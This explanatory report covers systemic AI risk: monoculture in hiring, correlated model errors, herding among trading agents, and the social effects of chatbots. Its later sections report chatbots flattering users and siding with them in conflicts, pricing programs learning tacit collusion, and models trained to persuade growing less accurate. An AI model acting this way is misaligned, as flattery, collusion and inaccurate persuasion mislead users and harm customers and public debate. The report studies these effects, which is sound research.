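# Responsible Deployment of AI at Scale: Systemic Risk Assessment and the Duties of Developers and Users

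## What makes a risk from AI systemic?

Systemic risk is the risk of damage to a whole system, such as a market, an institution or public debate, and not only to individuals within it. Economists developed the idea to describe banking crises. Researchers and lawmakers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because very many people and organisations use the same few general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A wrong answer from such a model usually harms only the people who rely on it, but millions of answers may damage the wider system. It must therefore be decided who should look for such damage before a model's release and who should answer for it afterwards.

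### From developer to affected person

A harm from an AI model usually involves several parties. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model and makes it available. The deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or employer, that uses an AI system in its own work or service. The user is an individual who uses the system, at work or privately. The affected person experiences the result and may never use the system. If a bank builds a language model into its loan process, the loan officer is the user, and an applicant the officer turns down is the affected person. The number of parties varies. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT for the public, so no separate deployer comes between it and a private user. In other cases, a software firm may adapt a developer's model and sell the product to the bank.

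No single party sees the whole chain from a model's training to its use. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, yet those capabilities are not visible from any one application. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce it, but the images may appear wherever the model is used. Outside the EU, the jurisdictions they studied place most of their legal duties on deployers, platforms and other firms that use AI, and few on model developers.

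OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. Two months earlier, the company counted more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. Much of the traffic runs through those businesses' own products. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that its programming interfaces, which let other firms' software call its models, handled more than 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, or more than 21 trillion a day. A patient who reads a letter that a hospital drafted through such an interface may not appear in any count of users.

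These are one company's figures for its own products. Microsoft publishes a broader estimate, which covers 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly a billion people. The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. It was 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore. The same model can therefore have a minor role in one country and be part of everyday operations in another.

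### The idea's origin in banking

The first detailed account of how a failure in one place spreads to a whole system came from banking. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave a widely cited definition: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They added that systemic risk can be recognised by correlation among most or all of the parts. A bank occasionally fails for reasons of its own, but when many fail together, something connects them.

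Kaufman and Scott distinguish three meanings of "systemic risk". The first is a macroshock, such as a collapse in asset prices, that hits most of the economy at about the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which only the first bank needs to suffer the initial shock. Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B; if the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and the failures continue until the loss reaches a bank with enough capital to absorb it. The third is a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors and lenders withdraw their money from other banks with similar exposures before they know which of those banks are sound.

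Kaufman and Scott found little evidence for the most familiar picture of systemic risk, a chain reaction of bank failures. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government protected all the creditors, but congressional staff calculated that without this protection, a loss of 60 cents on the dollar would have made only 27 of those banks insolvent. The actual loss was less than 6 cents on the dollar. During the Great Depression, 6% of American banks failed in 1930, 11% in 1931, 8% in 1932 and 28% in 1933. Most of these banks were small, and bad local business conditions were the main cause of the failures. Depositors' runs rarely if ever ruined a solvent bank, and trouble spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures.

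Kaufman and Scott wrote five years before the 2008 crisis, and mainly about the United States, so their doubts about contagion call for some caution. Their finding about resemblance between institutions applies more readily to AI than the idea of failure spreading from one institution to the next. Two hospitals that have never dealt with each other can make the same mistake on the same day because both rely on the same model.

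After 2008, the EU wrote a definition of systemic risk into law. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The definition includes damage beyond the banks, to firms and households that had no part in the failure, but it did not settle how to apply the term. That same year, the economist John Taylor asked in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* whether regulators could use the term to identify dangerous firms in advance, and found it as "vague and amorphous" as when Kaufman and Scott wrote.

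Systemic risk is harder for AI regulators to assess than for financial regulators. A bank's capital gives a rough measure of how much loss the bank can bear. Public debate and the labour market have no equivalent measure, and people disagree about what a breakdown of either would look like.

### Misuse, malfunction and widespread deployment

One way to distinguish systemic risks from other AI risks is by their cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as invented facts and flawed code, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's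 control with no clear way to regain it. In the report, systemic risks "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy. The report examines two: effects on the labour market, and effects on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

A risk from AI can be systemic even if no one intends harm and the model has no defect. If employers hire fewer junior writers because a model drafts good text cheaply, the model is working as its developer intended, and a tester who looks only for wrong or dangerous answers would pass it.

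The list has only two entries partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The categories also overlap. When a model gives one reader an invented fact, that is a malfunction. If it produces many invented facts and people stop trusting reliable sources, the same defect has a systemic effect, and a scheme that sorts risks by cause has no obvious place for it.

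### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, start from the damage instead. They compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew out four criteria:

- Scale and scope: the harm reaches a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: a group or institution suffers harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.
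- Irreversibility: the harm may last, and later corrections may not undo it.
- Complexity: connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Discrimination is an example of how the criteria apply. One biased answer is objectionable but is not a systemic risk. A model that repeats the bias across millions of interactions can affect a substantial portion of a protected group, which meets the criterion of scale. The harm becomes collective when disadvantages in work, housing and credit compound one another and change the group's position in society. Other firms add complexity when they build products on the model and pass the bias on, perhaps in a stronger form. An apology or a model update does not restore the opportunities people have already lost.

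The criteria guide judgement but set no numerical thresholds. Hacker and colleagues also word two of them loosely, saying that systemic harm exceeds the sum of individual harms "at times" and is "potentially" irreversible. Two careful assessors could therefore apply the list to the same model and disagree. The list applies to any model with enough influence, whereas the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, a limit that Hacker and colleagues criticise.

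They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. The simplest involves a single model in very wide use. If a leading language model produces systematically biased output, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, even though the firms have no dealings with one another. This is a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide.

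Several models can produce a similar result if they are enough alike, and researchers can measure how alike they are. In finance, for example, institutions train their models on similar data, the models react alike in a period of stress, and their combined trades make prices swing further. This is similar to Kaufman and Scott's common shock, except that depositors in a bank run respond to a resemblance they perceive between banks, while trading models can move together without anyone having noticed that they are alike.

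At the level of model and platform, a service with a huge audience multiplies the model's effects. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot available on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexualised images of people without their consent. A standalone image generator can make such images too, but X let users make them and reach an audience in the same place. Recommendation systems also belong at this level, because a system that selects posts for the attention they attract learns from what people click, and its selections shape what they click next.

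The level of model and institution covers AI used by institutions with power over people, such as police forces, courts and lenders. For example, a predictive policing system uses past records to advise where officers should patrol. If earlier policing concentrated on certain districts, the records reflect that, and the system sends officers back to them. The officers then record more offences there, and those records can enter the next forecast. An unfair pattern that began with human decisions now looks like a neutral calculation, which makes it harder to challenge.

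A single case can belong to more than one level. Grok, for example, is both a single model and part of a platform. The levels are most useful for identifying who could have noticed a problem. A developer can test its own model for bias, but it cannot learn from those tests that a rival's model has the same bias or that a police force feeds the output back into its records.

### When many faults become a collective harm

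An invented example shows why scale alone does not make a harm collective. Suppose that people hold 2 billion conversations a day with one AI model, and that a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000. The rate is 0.001%, which sounds negligible. The number of faults is

2,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000 a day,

or about 7.3 million a year. Suppose further that the faults are unrelated. One person gets a wrong train time, another a wrong dose for a medicine, a third a bad summary of a contract. Some of these faults do serious harm, and the total may be grave. It is still a sum. If the developer prevented one fault, the other 19,999 would do exactly as much damage as before, and in principle someone could compensate each victim separately. In symbols, if *hᵢ* is the harm that fault *i* would do on its own and *H* is the harm that all of them do together, then *H* equals the sum of the *hᵢ*. A collective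 harm exists when *H* is larger than that sum.

Hacker and colleagues make a similar distinction for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A wrong birthday is a local problem. ChatGPT's false statement linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children was a serious wrong to him, but Hacker and colleagues do not think such cases are necessarily systemic if they remain rare.

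For the risk to be systemic, the faults must also be connected, for example by timing and place. Suppose one candidate wins a regional election by 5,000 votes, and all 20,000 of a day's faults gave voters in that region the wrong closing time for polling stations, so that they arrived too late to vote. If 13,000 of the misled voters favoured the loser and 7,000 the winner, their votes would have reversed the result. Each misled voter has lost one vote, but the region as a whole has a representative it would not have chosen, and that loss falls equally on residents who have never used AI. If the same faults were spread over a hundred elections with comfortable margins, *H* would again equal the sum, although the error rate would be the same.

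People's reactions can also connect the faults. Users who hear about them cannot tell which answers are wrong, so they may begin to doubt the other 1,999,980,000 conversations too, and perhaps accurate sources elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues count this erosion of trust in information, including the evidence that courts use, as a collective harm. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they do not show how much trust is lost for a given volume of falsehoods. If people check important answers against a second source, 20,000 faults a day might change little of what they believe. The size of the collective harm cannot be determined from the number of faults alone, because it depends on how people and institutions respond.

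## What happens when many organisations rely on the same or similar AI models?

Monoculture is another way in which faults become connected. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can do damage even under normal conditions, without an unusual event like a crop disease, and even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Most research on AI monoculture concerns hiring, because researchers can count how many employers turned down the same person.

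### How a better tool can leave every firm worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Neither firm knows how good the candidates are, so each either asks its own recruiter to rank them or buys a ranking from a software vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but every firm that buys it gets the same one. A randomly chosen firm hires first and takes the top candidate on its list. The other firm then takes the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

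If both firms use the software, the firm that hires second gets the candidate in second place on the shared list. If both use recruiters, the second firm's recruiter has made a separate judgement and may well have a different favourite, who is still available. The argument rests on two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list. At equal accuracy, the firm that hires second therefore does better with its own ranking than with a copy of its rival's.
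- The firm that hires second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

Suppose now that the software starts out exactly as accurate as the recruiters and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the software does better with its own recruiter, because of the first condition. Once the software is almost perfect, the firm does better to switch. Somewhere in between, the two options are worth the same. Write *A* for the algorithm and *H* for the human recruiter. Let *U*(A) be the expected value of the person a firm hires when it goes first with the algorithm, and *U*(A,H) the value when it goes second with a recruiter after its rival used the algorithm. At the tipping point,

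*U*(A) + *U*(A,A) = *U*(H) + *U*(A,H) < *U*(H) + *U*(H,H).

The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right side is the total when both use recruiters. The equals sign marks the point of indifference, and the second condition gives the inequality. If the algorithm improves slightly, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than before it came on the market. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

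The loss is small in most of their examples. In one with three candidates it is about 4%, and in one with three firms the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard statistical model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in an example with 15 candidates the second firm does better with the shared list. If the software is accurate enough, both firms gain from it despite the overlap. The theorem proves that the paradox can happen but does not establish how often it does.

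In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of Kleinberg and Raghavan.) They call this reassuring, although half is still a lot to lose. The bound also assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A tool with a strong bias against some group breaks the second assumption, and without that assumption the loss has no fixed limit. The calculation covers only what firms gain, so when every firm overlooks a good applicant, it includes the value the firms missed but not the applicant's own loss.

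### The systemic exclusion rate

For applicants, the more direct measure is the systemic exclusion rate, the share of applicants whom every firm rejects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated it for firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. Take 20 such firms and 10,000 applicants. If the firms' choices are independent, each applicant has a 0.75 chance of rejection at each firm, and the chance of rejection at all of them is

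0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

If 10,000 people each apply to the same 20 firms, and each firm independently interviews a quarter of them, roughly 30 people get no interview anywhere. If all 20 firms use one model, they interview the same quarter, and 7,500 people (75%) get no interview. Kim and colleagues let the firms choose at random among 20 language models from five companies, and about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere, which would be 2,000 people. A mix of models therefore excludes far fewer people than a single model, but roughly 60 times as many as independent choices would.

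The 0.3% figure assumes that the firms choose independently, as if each held its own lottery. A higher exclusion rate can come from shared good judgement as well as from shared mistakes. Twenty recruiters with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be justified if some applicants suit the job badly.

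### Do different models make the same mistakes?

To separate mistakes from good judgement, Kim and colleagues studied cases where two models are both wrong. They used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the model-sharing site HuggingFace, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had the 20 models from the hiring test rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and compared some of these ratings with ratings the researchers made themselves.

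Each question in Helm has one right answer and three wrong ones, so two models that both err would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. In fact they did so 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models agreed more often when wrong if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern holds, organisations that each buy the best model available will make increasingly similar errors as the models improve. However, the newest models in the hiring test date from 2024, and the same percentages may not apply to today's models.

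Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute the comparison with chance. (Garg and Raghavan each worked on one of the studies already described.) Their objection is that some questions are harder than others, and models can agree for that reason alone. An invented example makes the point. Two models each answer half of all questions correctly. If every question is equally hard and the models are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on

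0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

of questions. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 10% right. On the easy ones, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The hard ones reverse those figures. The models now match on 82% of questions, although they have nothing in common except the test.

Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question using item response theory, a method from educational testing. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that many models choose also counts as difficult. Once the baseline accounted for difficulty, much of the correlation in both collections disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

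This does not settle the matter, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. When they analysed those models alone, the correlation between them was close to zero. It appeared only when they added other companies' models. If every OpenAI model gets a question wrong, the question simply looks hard unless other models get it right, which shows that OpenAI's models share a weakness. The more alike all the models in a set are, the harder it is to detect their similarity. Jo and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the Helm models are independent or so similar that the test cannot detect the similarity. On HuggingFace, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at,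 and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, which is partly a judgement about what matters. An applicant whom 20 firms reject is in the same position whether the models share a flaw or the CV was hard to read, but the remedy differs, because a different model will help only if the models share a flaw.

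### Evidence from hiring

The largest real dataset dates from before employers had language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommends the applicant or does not. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so the models for different employers often work from the same data about that person. Some employers also shared a model.

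Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from any. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications, so if the decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of people would be rejected from all ten. This is a rough calculation, but Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rate for each position and also found more total rejection than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications. They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody was shut out of the whole market. But applicants who kept to the kinds of position that similar people applied for would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

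Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the single vendor, citing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, total rejection was no more common than chance predicts. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, so even independent recruiters would reject some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster on the same people, and the vendor's models are a likely cause, but the data do not show how much clustering would remain if the firms used different vendors.

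An experiment with language models separates the two causes better. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different companies, each both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Bone and colleagues changed only the name and graduation date of one candidate, to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time.

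The exclusion rate was 5.6% among base models and 17.3% among finished models. Most of the increase came from better judgement, because the finished models gave more weight to skills and degree subjects and so agreed more often on which candidate was stronger. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for those under 40. Qualifications cannot explain that gap, because the candidates differed only in the signals that Bone and colleagues changed. The models were small enough to run on one chip and read short profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial hiring software. But the age gap is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task, which was the same for both groups.

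A check of one employer could easily miss such a bias. If ten employers each have a different prejudice, most applicants can still find one that isn't prejudiced against them, but if all ten share even a moderate prejudice, the applicants it affects cannot. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure how much firms' biases overlap, which no firm can determine from its own records.

### Applicants may gain on average

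Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, object that studies of exclusion do not account for the number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 500 vacancies and firms fill them all, 500 people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture changes which applicants go without jobs, but not how many.

Applicants as a group do better under monoculture, where all firms use the same scores. Anyone with a high enough score gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. When firms judge separately, an applicant may impress only one or two of them and has to accept what they offer. Firms do worse under monoculture. When they judge separately, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another, so the market as a whole picks out the strongest people even if each firm judges poorly. With a shared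 score, an applicant underrated by one firm is underrated by all of them. Some strong applicants are therefore more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but also more likely to get nothing, and whether they would prefer monoculture depends on how much risk they can bear.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one language model. With one model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This smaller advantage helps people who cannot apply widely. For the firms, a single randomly chosen model was the worst of the language-model arrangements, as Peng and Garg predict. Firms did best with the newest model from each AI company.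 Those models were more alike than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

The results on exclusion and on welfare are compatible because they describe different stages of hiring. Firms can interview as many or as few people as they like, so the number of people who get no interview can rise, but the number without a job cannot rise as long as firms fill every post. That assumption fits university places better than jobs, since an employer who sees no suitable candidate may leave a post empty. It fits lending even less well, because a bank has no fixed number of loans to give out. Peng and Garg also leave out bias. If a shared model marks down older applicants, they can be worse off even when the total number of jobs is unchanged.

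The philosophical debate has moved in a similar direction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and gives more weight to the objection that a single algorithm makes worse use of information than several different ones.

### Training models to fail separately

Organisations that have only one dataset between them may still be able to avoid making the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this is possible, measuring the chance that all *k* models get the same person wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about a certain applicant 10% of the time. If three firms use copies of one model, the chance that all three are wrong is 10%. If each firm trains its model on separate data, that chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

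Training several models on the same data with different random settings is cheaper than collecting separate data for each. Cohen and colleagues show that this works only if the error came from the random settings, in which case the chance of a joint failure can shrink exponentially with the number of models. If the data lack something, more training runs add almost nothing. For example, suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path. A random set of 1,000 training records has a 37% chance of containing nobody like that, in which case every model trained on it may reject such people. To bring the chance down to 1%, the firms need about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

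They also cite an earlier result that, under certain conditions, two models each trained on half the data are less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all of it. Each firm then has a slightly weaker model, which brings back the problem Kleinberg and Raghavan described. Applicants and the market as a whole benefit, but any single firm would do better with the more accurate model. The theory covers yes-or-no decisions and does not yet extend to models built on a common base. Most organisations that use language models rely on models of this kind, because they adapt one that someone else has trained.

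### Herding in markets and among AI agents

Unlike the employers in these studies, traders react to one another's decisions, because each purchase moves the price that other traders see. Traders may herd, which means following one another's behaviour instead of their own information, and a shared error can then grow.

Different language models can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models that are now old, for forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in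 the same direction. Even so, an analyst who consulted all three models would have learned less than from three independent opinions. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how herding could arise among AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. Their setting is a future electricity grid in which agents buy and sell power for households, power companies and traders. The scenario has four steps:

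1. A favourable weather forecast or an optimistic report on renewable energy appears. Several trading agents classify it as good news.
2. The agents buy electricity contracts automatically, and the price rises a little.
3. Other agents and human traders, whose strategy is to follow price movements, see the rise and buy as well. The price rises further.
4. Trade publications report the increase. Agents that scan the news read these reports as more good news, and the cycle begins again.

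The electricity price moves away from production costs and what people need. Then a large power plant fails, or some traders take their profits, and the same agents follow the price down. Darius and colleagues compare the result to the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices on American financial markets suddenly collapsed.

A hypothetical calculation shows why similarity between trading agents matters. Suppose that every 1% rise in price prompts purchases that raise it by another *r*%. An initial rise of 1% then grows to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. The price rises by 2% if *r* = 0.5 and by 10% if *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, it keeps rising unless something outside the cycle stops it. When half the traders follow prices and the other half sell when a price looks too high, *r* stays low. If most of them use similar models with similar strategies, *r* increases,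 even though no individual agent has changed.

Darius and colleagues reasoned through this scenario but did not simulate it. They assume agents of the same type and acknowledge that real trading agents may have rules for getting out in time. The evidence they cite for herding in energy markets includes the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when market participants followed one another during extreme swings in the oil price. Herding can therefore happen without AI, but automated agents could make it faster, and in an electricity grid it might cause blackouts as well as financial losses.

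Interaction can also keep prices steady but too high. In a second scenario, competing power companies use pricing programs, often from outside vendors, that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies. Customers pay cartel prices, but investigators would find no message proposing a cartel. A developer that tested one of these programs in isolation would see it respond sensibly to market conditions, just as a test of a single trading agent would show a reasonable purchase after a good weather forecast.

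## How can everyday use by millions of people harm society?

Ordinary chatbot use can harm society without the interaction between AI systems that makes competing pricing programs harmful. If millions of people ask a model for advice, arguments or finished work every day, small changes in how they think, treat one another and earn a living can add up. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call these risks accumulative. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so researchers have to follow people over weeks or months to detect any effects. Most of the effects they have found this way are small, and it is often unclear whether AI caused them.

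### Flattery and emotional reliance

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single answers, and people like answers that take their side. This rewards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users more than they deserve. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was too sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

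In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a flattering version were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were right than those who used a critical one, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again, so a developer that removes flattery may lose users. The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

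*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. People who discussed personal problems with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in mood. But people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so flattery may do less harm in everyday conversations.

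A chatbot's warmth can also create attachment without any lasting benefit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at the end of conversations had risen faster among users of the friendlier versions. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Friendliness had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

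Lawsuits over chatbots concern users who came to severe harm, but most people use chatbots for practical tasks. The best evidence on that kind of use comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked the sites. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. During the experiment, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

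An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small for any one person. But suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 10 million of 100 million users are severely lonely. If everyone's loneliness fell by that amount, the number of severely lonely users would drop to about 8.4 million.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, whose members could earn $80 for staying off AI. Broader measures of well-being did not change. The experiment tested the effect of stopping on established users, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

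Only surveys cover longer periods, and they make cause and effect harder to separate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for conversations with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those more deeply engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. However, people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single-question measure. It did not on a broader and more stable measure, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

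If chatbots do displace human company, people who have never used AI can lose company too, such as a colleague whom nobody asks for advice any more. This would make it a collective harm, but none of these studies measured loneliness among the users' friends and colleagues.

### Persuasion and public information

One chatbot can argue the same side in millions of conversations at once, far more than a human canvasser could, and it may also be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. In text chats about British policy, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, even though the debaters had three weeks' notice and cash bonuses. The AI was also more than three times as effective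 as the canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

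When chatbots make more claims, those claims can be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade and up to 27% more persuasive when prompted to. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when the other side was making things up. Persuasive chatbots could therefore fill public debate with errors that voters do not notice. They could also improve debate, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

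Chatbots probably would not have such large effects outside an experiment. The researchers paid people to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and many people avoid politics when they have the choice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever an opportunity arose in ordinary conversation. Over eight weeks, users' attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single conversation devoted to the topic.

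The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the attitude experiments again, five to ten months later. A change of opinion does not reliably lead to action either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes had no visible relation to its effects on behaviour.

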